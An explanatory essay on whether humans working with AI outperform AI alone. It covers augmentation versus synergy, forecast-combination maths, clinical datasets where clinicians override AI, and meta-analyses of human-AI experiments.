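# Whether AI with human judgement outperforms AI alone, and what human review adds

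## The question and the terms it needs

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside software that marks suspicious areas, or a programmer may correct code that a language model wrote. Many people believe AI gives adequate results only when someone works with it and checks its output. Others argue that on a growing number of tasks, the person no longer improves the result or makes it worse. Both sides can cite experiments, partly because those experiments often compare different things.

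A doctor examines a scan to decide whether a patient has a certain disease. An AI system analyses the same scan and gives its own yes or no. The doctor weighs that answer against her own judgement and records a diagnosis. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses a case like this throughout and gives each element a letter: X for the patient's true condition, H for the doctor's own judgement, A for the AI's output and F for the final diagnosis. Counting how often H, A and F each match X over a few hundred patients gives the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the combination, which here means any arrangement in which both contribute to one result. The doctor has to form H without seeing A, because otherwise the accuracy measured for the human alone would partly reflect the AI's answer.

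A combination achieves *augmentation* if it does better than the human alone, meaning Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), where Pr is probability. It achieves *synergy* if it also does better than the AI alone, meaning Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) as well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses both terms this way. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) calls synergy "complementarity" and defines it as the combination having a smaller error than both the human alone and the AI alone. This definition also covers tasks with numerical answers, where errors vary in size.

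In a hypothetical trial, a doctor alone correctly assesses 70 of 100 patients, the AI alone 85, and the two together 80. The combination is ten percentage points more accurate than the doctor but five points less accurate than the AI, so the trial could be called a success or a failure depending on which comparison is reported.

Real experiments produce this pattern too. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one in which participants sorted genuine from fake hotel reviews and, in a separate task, classified images of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

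| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Combination | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (invented) | 70 | 85 | 80 | yes | no |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | yes | no |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | yes | yes |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. The experiment did not directly test this hypothesis about the two results.

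The disputed claim is about adequate results, but neither definition mentions adequacy. A result is adequate if it meets a fixed standard, whereas synergy depends on how the combination compares with the person and the AI working alone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve synergy just by being less bad together than apart. For people to be necessary for adequate accuracy, the AI alone must fall below the standard and the combination must meet it. In the invented trial, no standard fits that description, because the AI alone scores 85 and the combination scores only 80. In the bird example, the AI alone scores 73 and the combination 90, so any standard above 73 and up to 90 fits. The claim about accuracy therefore depends on how the combination compares with the AI alone, however much it improves on the human.

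Experiments on people working with AI usually don't test the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather experiments on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The agents extracted 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance between two conditions) from 420 papers. Only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

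### Three reasons for wanting a person involved

The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule could have any of three purposes. The senior engineer may be there to improve the code by catching mistakes, to be the person who answers for the change, or to stop the rare change that would take down a service. "Adequate results require humans" can mean any of these, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

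The accuracy reading is the easiest to test, with an experiment that measures all three results on realistic cases, using the people who would do the work and an AI system of the kind now in use. The answer holds for that task and that system. If a newer model raised the AI's score on the bird images from 73 to 95, the old combination's score of 90 would no longer be a reason to involve people, although a new combination might still score above 95.

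Accuracy scores cannot refute the responsibility reading. After a wrong diagnosis, the patient may want someone who can explain the decision and bear the consequences, and a hospital cannot offer software for that role. Ferrario and colleagues note that many discussions of AI advice start from a setting in which the human is accountable for the final decision. The relevant evidence is legal and institutional: who must sign, what that person could see, how long they had, whether they had the authority to refuse, and whom courts and employers blamed afterwards. A signature can also be a formality. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Straits Times cites the phrase as a warning against giving people the final say in a system that leaves them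 little real control.

On the safety reading, people guard against a system that acts wrongly because of a fault, an attacker's interference or goals its makers did not intend. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do this. If a system takes one disastrous action in 10,000, a reviewer who catches every one raises average accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The share of harmful actions that reviewers stop matters more, as do the number of harmless ones they block and the time they have to decide. In military targeting, software has cut some decisions from hours to minutes or seconds, and that time limit alone puts human control in doubt.

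These purposes can conflict. In the invented example, where doctors score 70, the AI 85 and the two together 80, a hospital might keep its doctors in charge because the law requires a responsible physician. It would then accept five more wrong diagnoses per hundred patients than the AI alone would make. Those extra errors may be defensible, but a report that gave only the ten-point gain over unaided doctors would hide them. Vaccaro and colleagues do, however, accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

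### Ways of joining a person and an AI

The simplest way to combine the two judgements is to average them. If a doctor puts the chance of disease at 40% and the AI puts it at 70%, a fixed rule gives 55% without anyone looking at the patient again. Similar rules work for yes-or-no answers. A clinic can count a patient as ill only if both the doctor and the AI answer yes, which reduces false alarms and can help when the disease is rare. Or it can count the patient as ill if either answers yes, which misses fewer cases and can help when the disease is common.

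More often, the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, as in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for their 2024 analysis. A doctor, for example, may adopt the AI's diagnosis, ignore it, or arrive at one that differs from both the AI's and the doctor's own first diagnosis.

In review with a right to override, the AI's answer stands unless a reviewer replaces it. The reviewer's task is critical review, which means examining an output for errors and then accepting, changing or rejecting it. This arrangement could have produced the result in the invented trial. If the doctor corrected 4 of the AI's 15 errors but replaced 9 of its 85 right answers with wrong ones, the score would fall from 85 to 80. The combination outperforms the AI alone only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

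Organisations can also divide cases between AI and people. Under *deferral*, a rule sends each case to one or the other, and the recipient alone decides it. Campagner and colleagues therefore distinguish deferral sharply from methods that use both judgements on the same case. A related arrangement splits a single case into sub-tasks, but this was rare in the older research. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance.

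Two further terms describe when the person acts. With a *human in the loop*, a person must act or approve before the system's output takes effect, as when a doctor must confirm each diagnosis. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when an operator watches a fleet of driverless cars that keep driving unless the operator stops them.

### Fitts, Meehl and the broken leg

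The question of how to share work between people and machines is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists on the future of American air-traffic control. The psychologists described four degrees of human participation: full automation, automatic control with human monitoring, semi-automatic control with people at the critical points, and control by people with better equipment. They then listed what people did better and what machines did better.

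| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it fully |
| Storing much information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
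| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues compared humans with the machines of their day and wrote that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. The left-hand column has held up less well than that caveat. Modern machine learning consists largely of inductive reasoning, or drawing general principles from masses of data, which no machine could do in 1951.

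Engineers still use the list. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a rough theory that correctly describes the main pattern, which is that people tend to automate tasks that machines do better. Critics object to treating strengths as fixed. They argue that adding a machine changes the person's job and creates new human strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned for. If the critics are right, a doctor's score without AI does not reliably predict what she will contribute with it.

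Fitts and colleagues considered people poor monitors of machines, a warning that bears directly on the human on the loop. In long quiet stretches, people get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and someone who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. The report recommended that machines instead monitor people and block dangerous mistakes. Its foreword conceded that readers might dispute this and called for experiments.

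Three years later the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction about people, in which an expert weighs the information mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book's conclusion that all but one of 16 to 20 studies, depending on which ones a reader admits, found the statistical method about equal to the clinician or better. In one of these studies, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Experienced counsellors did no better than the clerk, although they had those numbers, several more tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student.

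Meehl was cautious about generalising this finding, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and little was known about the clinicians' skill. Later work has mostly supported him. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas had a substantial advantage in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the rest the two methods were similarly accurate. Meehl later wrote that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician.

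Most of this research compared the human alone with the formula alone, but one study in Meehl's book also tested the combination. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students, and eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation. Counsellors who predicted poorly caught up with the good ones once they could use the statistical table, which is augmentation. But there was no synergy, because counsellors who saw the equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation itself, although this result was only of borderline statistical significance.

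Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose an equation predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the equation because it doesn't take the injury into account. In Campagner and colleagues' version for the clinic, the doctor must catch some sick patients whom the AI misses and clear some healthy ones whom it flags. This condition is weak, since one patient of each kind would satisfy it. The grade-predicting counsellors had interviewed every student for most of an hour and surely knew things the equation did not. But they had difficulty distinguishing real exceptions, like the broken leg, from cases in which they merely felt that the equation was wrong.

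## When a human and an AI together can beat the better of the two

### Averaging two estimates

Synergy is easiest to analyse when the answer is a number. Suppose that a sales manager and an AI system each forecast next month's sales, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let sH and sA be the spreads (standard deviations) of their errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors. If r is 0, the manager's miss gives no clue to the AI's. If r is close to 1, both overshoot in the same months. A weighted average puts weight w on the manager and 1 − w on the AI. Its error variance, which is the average squared miss, is

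w²·sH² + (1 − w)²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sA·sH

When w = 0, the combined variance equals sA², the variance of the AI alone. Shifting a very small weight w to the manager changes it by about 2w·sA·(r·sH − sA). This change is negative, and the manager should get positive weight, only if the correlation r is below sA/sH, the ratio of the AI's error spread to the manager's. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) contains a proof of the general version, in which either forecaster may be the better one.

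If sA = 1, sH = 2 and r = 0, the manager's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's and uncorrelated with them. The AI alone has an error variance of 1 and the manager alone has 4. An equal average has 1.25, which is far better than the manager but worse than the AI, so it achieves augmentation without synergy. The best weighting puts 0.2 on the manager and lowers the variance to 0.8. A clearly weaker forecaster can therefore cut the AI's error variance by a fifth, but only if given a small weight. The gain shrinks quickly as the errors become more correlated.

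| Correlation r | Best weight on the manager | Error variance (AI alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

The bottom row looks odd because the best combination moves away from the manager's forecast. This happens when both forecasters overshoot in the same months and the manager overshoots further. A manager's forecast above the AI's is then a sign that the AI's is too high as well. The statistical gain is real, but it isn't what people usually mean by adding human judgement.

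The economists Bates and Granger popularised this kind of calculation in 1969 (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, *Forecast combinations*, 2022). With the right weights, the combined variance is never higher than that of the better forecast. But the right weights depend on sA, sH and r, which someone has to estimate from past cases. In practice, simple equal averages often beat weights estimated this way, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Equal weights work well among forecasts of similar quality, but Wang and colleagues note that adding inaccurate ones can make the average worse, so equal weights are of limited help to an organisation that pairs people with a much better AI. With uncorrelated errors, an equal average beats the AI only while the person's error spread is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

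A better AI also leaves less to gain from adding a human. If the AI's spread in the example falls from 1 to 0.5 while the manager stays the same, the correlation must be below 0.25 instead of 0.5 for the combination to beat the AI alone. Even with no correlation, the manager's best weight is then 6%, and including her reduces the variance by only 6%. That would still count as synergy under the usual definition, which Ferrario and colleagues object to because it ignores the size of the gain and the cost of the person's time.

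### Where shared errors come from

People and AI systems make the same mistakes partly because they work from the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this with a large pool of equally informative cues, such as test results, old records and things a doctor notices at the bedside. The person and the AI each see some of the cues, and they may see some of the same ones. Each reports the average of what they saw. In this model, the correlation between their errors is the number of shared cues divided by the square root of (the AI's cues × the person's cues).

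Suppose the AI has 100 cues and the person 25, which again makes the person's error spread twice the AI's. If the AI has all 25 of the person's cues, the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5, the point at which the person's weight falls to zero. If it has only 15, the correlation is 0.3, and the best average reduces the variance by 4%. In this model, then, the averaging condition means that the person must know something the AI does not. Exchanging the cues themselves would help more than exchanging conclusions. Pooling all 110 distinct cues would reduce the variance by 9%, because it would count the 15 shared ones only once.

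The main danger that Amin and colleagues study is double counting. Many people treat an AI's agreement as an independent second opinion, even when the AI based its answer on the same X-ray they have just read. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect. A perfect statistical reasoner would allow for the overlap, so seeing the AI's answer would never make them less accurate. For people who don't allow for it, the damage depends on the share of the AI's cues that they already have. If that share is above half, advice from a weak AI makes them less accurate than working alone.

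A stronger AI helps such a person more, but past some point the AI does better alone. Suppose the person's own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge that everyone starts with (precision is the inverse of variance). If she already has a quarter of the AI's cues, the formula gives that point as where the AI's evidence is 2.6 times as precise as hers. If she has half of them, it is 1.4 times. If she has more than three quarters, the two together never beat the better of the two, however able the AI is. These figures come from a stylised model of one stylised bias, and the threshold would be higher for a person who learned to discount the overlap.

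*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human errors with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025. The correlation between them was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, and 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of each effect.

Their error figures allow a rough check against the averaging rule, ignoring any bias in the forecasts. On ForecastBench, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than people, and the ratio of the smaller error spread to the larger was 0.94. That is just below the correlation between the errors, so the human forecasts should get no positive weight. On the survey experiments, people were more accurate and the ratio was 0.60, well above the correlation of 0.22, so giving GPT-5 some weight should help.

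The ForecastBench result calls for caution. Its human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, so the data are unusual in some way. Some correlation between forecasters' errors is also unavoidable. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will miss by the same amount, however differently they reason.

Byun and Wilder also study how someone can safely use an AI's answers without knowing how good the AI is. They compare the combination with the human alone, so their results are about augmentation. If the person can assume that the AI's answers track the truth at least a little and that its errors are not positively correlated with her own, giving the AI some small weight is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, this is guaranteed only when the AI is good enough, and the person's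 own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Telling GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer, or to look for what others had missed, often lowered the correlation, but it became negative in only one case, on the survey experiments. There, the safe combination had 6% less error than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

### Yes-or-no decisions

When a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is ill, their answers can't be averaged. Exactly one of them is right, so the result depends on whose answer becomes the final diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues describe each case with three digits, which show in order whether the doctor's own judgement, the AI's output and the final diagnosis were right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight patterns. The counts below come from two of the seven clinical datasets they analysed. In all seven, clinicians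 made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Doctor, AI and final diagnosis all right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Doctor and AI right, final diagnosis wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Doctor rightly kept her answer against the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Doctor wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
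| 011 | Doctor rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Doctor wrongly kept her answer against the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Doctor and AI wrong, final diagnosis right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Doctor, AI and final diagnosis all wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Three conditions on these patterns matter:

- *Human Correction*: when the final diagnosis sides with the doctor against the AI, the doctor is right more often than not. In symbols, Pr(101) > Pr(010).
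- *Algorithmic Correction*: when the final diagnosis sides with the AI against the doctor, the AI is right more often than not, so Pr(011) > Pr(100).
- *Agreement*: when the doctor and the AI give the same answer, the final diagnosis is that answer, so Pr(110) = Pr(001) = 0.

The link to synergy takes only subtraction. The final diagnosis is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111. The AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the final accuracy removes the two patterns they have in common, and the same step works for the doctor:

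Pr(F = X) − Pr(A = X) = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

Pr(F = X) − Pr(H = X) = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

Synergy means that both lines are positive (Campagner and colleagues, Theorem 4). In each line, the first bracket measures how well the combination settles disagreements between the human and the AI. The second is a penalty for abandoning correct shared answers more often than wrong ones.

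Under Agreement the penalty is zero, so synergy occurs exactly when Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold (Theorem 1). Proposition 2 covers the case where the AI is more accurate than the doctor, again under Agreement. Both are right in patterns 110 and 111, so the AI's lead must come from the cases where they disagree: Pr(011) + Pr(010) > Pr(101) + Pr(100). Rearranged, this is Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(101) − Pr(010). If Human Correction holds, the right-hand side is positive, so the left-hand side is positive too, which means Algorithmic Correction also holds. Human Correction alone is therefore necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is more accurate. A doctor who spots some real broken-leg cases still fails this condition if she imagines more of them than she spots.

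### Seven clinical datasets

The knee study's dataset holds 1,548 decisions by radiologists looking for lesions on MRI scans. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80% and the combination 77%. Radiologist and AI disagreed 507 times. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of those cases and were right in 202 and wrong in 238, so Human Correction failed by 36 cases. The combination lost another 10 cases when radiologists abandoned answers they had shared with the AI. Together these losses account for the whole gap of 46 between the combination and the AI.

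The radiologists did better when they changed their minds. They switched 67 times and were right 46 times. Overall, they settled 49% of the disagreements correctly, compared with the 56% they would have got by always siding with the AI.

The combination failed to beat the AI even though the radiologist and the AI often made different mistakes. Both were wrong in only 83 cases, so someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would have reached about 95%. The combination would have beaten the AI if the radiologists had accepted its answer in just 47 of the 238 cases where they wrongly rejected it, and changed nothing else.

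Endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions were 77% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 80% accurate. The endoscopists and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 decisions, about twice as many as if their errors had been independent. Even choosing correctly every time they disagreed would therefore have given only 87% accuracy. But the endoscopists were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their own answer despite the AI disagreeing, and they chose the correct answer in 69% of all disagreements.

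| Dataset | Human alone | AI alone | Combination | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | no |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | no |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | no |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | yes |
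| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | yes |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | yes |

Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than clinicians alone in all seven datasets (augmentation), and more accurate than the better of the two in three (synergy). In those three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the combination fell between the two. Seven datasets are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is relevant to whether people remain necessary as AI improves.

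In the four failures that Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and they wrongly rejected its answer five to eleven times as often as they wrongly followed it. Clinicians overrode the AI often, but in the wrong cases. This explanation fits the counts better than the paper's "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

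The gain was largest on the spinal X-rays, at about nine percentage points over both the human and the AI, but this figure comes from only 288 decisions. The results also show that Agreement is not essential. The orthopaedic surgeons abandoned 16 correct answers they had shared with the AI and only 10 wrong ones, but they resolved disagreements so well that this loss hardly mattered.

Theorem 4 is a rearranged definition, so no data could refute it, and these datasets can only show which of its terms went wrong in each case. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, but the other five used a simulated AI, which may not make errors on the same cases as a real one. None of the seven was a controlled test of the theory, and some of the gains over the human alone may come from the second look that every clinician got. In 245 colorectal decisions, the clinician and the AI were both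 wrong at first but the final diagnosis was right, so the clinician can't have simply adopted the AI's answer.

### Why no fixed rule is always safe

If doctors settle disagreements with an AI badly, a hospital might use a formula instead, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula comes with a useful guarantee.

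Their theorem assumes a yes-or-no question on which each party gives a probability. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 75% chance of disease, 75% have it. A fixed, non-random rule turns these probabilities alone into an answer, and accuracy is the only goal. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties, whatever the patients are like. This requires much less than synergy, yet every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain.

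An invented example with 18 patients, built the way their proof is, shows what goes wrong.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | healthy |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | ill |
| 6 | 1 | 3/4 | ill |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | healthy |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | ill |
| 6 | 3/4 | 1 | ill |

Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives eight patients a 3/4 probability of disease, and six of them are ill. If each party diagnoses disease whenever its probability is above one half, each is right about 15 patients. If they average their probabilities instead, they diagnose disease in all four of the healthy patients, because the average of 1/3 and 3/4 is 54%. They are then right about only 14 patients, fewer than either party alone. Following the more confident party gives the same 14, because 75% confidence in disease is higher than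 67% confidence in health.

Calibration describes the doctor and the AI separately. Of all the patients to whom the doctor gives a 3/4 chance of being ill, three quarters are ill, but none of those to whom the AI gives 1/3 are. Someone with a record of past cases would notice that patients with this pair of estimates are always healthy, and would get all 18 right.

The theorem leaves synergy possible but not guaranteed. Averaging may work very well in a given clinic, but the two parties' calibrated probabilities are not enough to show that it will. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that can help. One is that the parties err independently, which nobody can assume of a doctor and an AI that read the same scan. The other is data from past cases that record both parties' answers and the truth. A deferral rule also needs this data to send each case to the right party.

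The exception for certainty allows a modest division of labour, in which one party decides by default and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Being 95% sure is not enough to justify stepping in, because a party that is 95% sure may be right less often than that in the cases where the other disagrees. Complete certainty is enough, provided the party is always right when it feels certain, because the other's disagreement then gives it no reason to doubt its answer.

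The theorem applies to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when a question has more than two possible answers. The theorem also doesn't cover a doctor who looks at the scan again after seeing the AI's answer, because she is then using more than the two probabilities.

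### Combining independent judgements

Two weak signals can together provide strong evidence if their errors are independent. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If one flags a patient and the other's verdict is unknown, the chance of disease is just 6.5%, because healthy people are so numerous that most flags are false. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. Two flags might therefore justify a risky treatment that one flag could not. If the AI merely repeated the doctor's reasoning, the chance would stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

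Real judgements fall between those extremes, so a good method of combining them has to estimate how independent they are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues built such a method for classifying images in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They distorted 1,200 photographs of objects and animals in 16 categories, each at four levels of noise. They had 145 people classify the images and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images and gave a probability for every category.

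The researchers then fitted a statistical model to images with known answers, to estimate how well each party's confidence tracked the correct answer and how strongly their underlying scores correlated. For a new image, the model used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to find the most likely category. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks, so a person and a network together gave more independent evidence than a pair of the same type.

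Steyvers and colleagues compared each human–network pair with a pair of people and a pair of networks. This is usually a harder test than synergy, since two people in their experiment did better than one. Some mixed pairs beat both even when the person was less accurate than the network, and others did when the network was less accurate than the person. But mixed pairs won only when the difference in accuracy fell within a narrow band, which would still have limits if human and machine errors were completely uncorrelated. The neural networks were standard designs of the 2010s, so we can infer little about current systems from their accuracy. But if AI becomes far more accurate than people at a task, the mixed pair will no longer win.

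Confidence ratings made a large difference on the noisiest images, where combining only the categories chosen by the person and the network gave the right answer 64% of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 69%, and adding the network's instead raised it to 71%. Using both, plus a correction for the categories each tended to confuse, raised it to 75%. On the clearest images, the full method improved accuracy only from 90% to 93%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists the same two requirements for people working with language models: each party must be more confident when it is more likely to be right, and the two must make their errors on different cases.

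In the image experiment, a computer combined the people's answers with the networks' after training on images with known answers. The people never saw the networks' answers, so they could not copy a mistake or reject a correct classification. By contrast, a radiologist who sees an AI's answer has to judge its reliability herself, usually without a record of how often she has been right when she and the AI disagreed.

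## What the pooled experiments show

Most experiments on human–AI combinations put people in the radiologist's position. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and find where it is larger or smaller. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their criteria, mainly that a paper report results for the human alone, the AI alone and the combination. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

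### The average result

Each effect size is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. To measure synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone in the same experiment. That was the AI for the fake reviews and the people for the bird images.

On average, human-AI combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 below whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone (0.07 to 0.39). On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

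Although the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better, adding a person had no clear average effect on the AI's performance (g = 0.30, interval −0.03 to 0.62). MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports that the combination did not beat the AI on its own, which readers could easily take to mean that people made the AI worse. The average of 0.30 covers two very different groups of experiments.

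### Who was stronger alone, and what the task was

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g against human alone | g against AI alone | g against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

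(Each column comes from its own statistical model, so pairs that should be identical, such as −0.53 and −0.54, differ slightly.)

The AI alone outperformed people alone in two thirds of the results. In those cases, people improved a lot with the AI's help, but the combination still scored well below the AI alone. When people were stronger alone, the combination outperformed both. The seven clinical datasets in the previous section showed the same pattern. It can't arise just because combinations score somewhere between people and AI, since they would then do worse than people alone whenever people were stronger.

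People therefore improved on the AI mainly in tasks they already did better than the AI. These results suggest that if a new model overtakes people at such a task, adding human judgement would start to reduce accuracy, at least when people make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. However, the comparison between the two groups of tasks is not itself an experiment, and the groups probably differ in ways other than whether people or AI did better.

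Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options or gave a number, combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or code, they did slightly better. That gain is uncertain because its interval, from −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the difference arises because creation tasks mix inventive work, which people do better, with routine work, which AI does at least as well.

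In the table, combinations on creation tasks beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, so the AI was probably weaker than the people in many of these tasks. This explanation for the advantage of creation tasks is less encouraging, because the advantage may have shrunk as models improved. The experiments date from before July 2023, and models have become much better at writing and programming since then.

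Several features that researchers had hoped would help made no clear difference. Synergy was −0.25 when the AI explained its answers and −0.21 when it didn't. It was −0.12 when participants saw how confident the AI was and −0.29 when they didn't. Both differences could be due to chance. Experts did not achieve significantly more synergy than other participants.

### The automated successor

The 2024 analysis hardly covered generative AI, which is the focus of AutoAnalysis. AI agents add new papers to AutoAnalysis as they appear, and Vaccaro and colleagues registered the search strategy, criteria and main analyses in advance.

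The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent retrieves the works that each qualifying paper cites and the works that cite it, then does the same for any of these that qualify. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent looked for the full text of each, kept 420 papers, and extracted each experiment's averages, standard deviations, group sizes and features.

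| | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| g against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| g against the better party | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no papers, so AutoAnalysis is close to an independent replication. The loss against the better party looks larger with generative AI (−0.35 versus −0.23), but the difference is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. When the researchers dropped eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant, so its direction is better established than its size.

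The 171 effect sizes on synergy come from 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. Experiments that tested the AI alone may have used different tasks or systems from those that didn't, so the loss of 0.35 may not apply to the others.

### Dividing the work

The most promising pattern in AutoAnalysis is that experiments which divided the work between people and AI, for example by giving each different sub-tasks, showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than experiments that did not.

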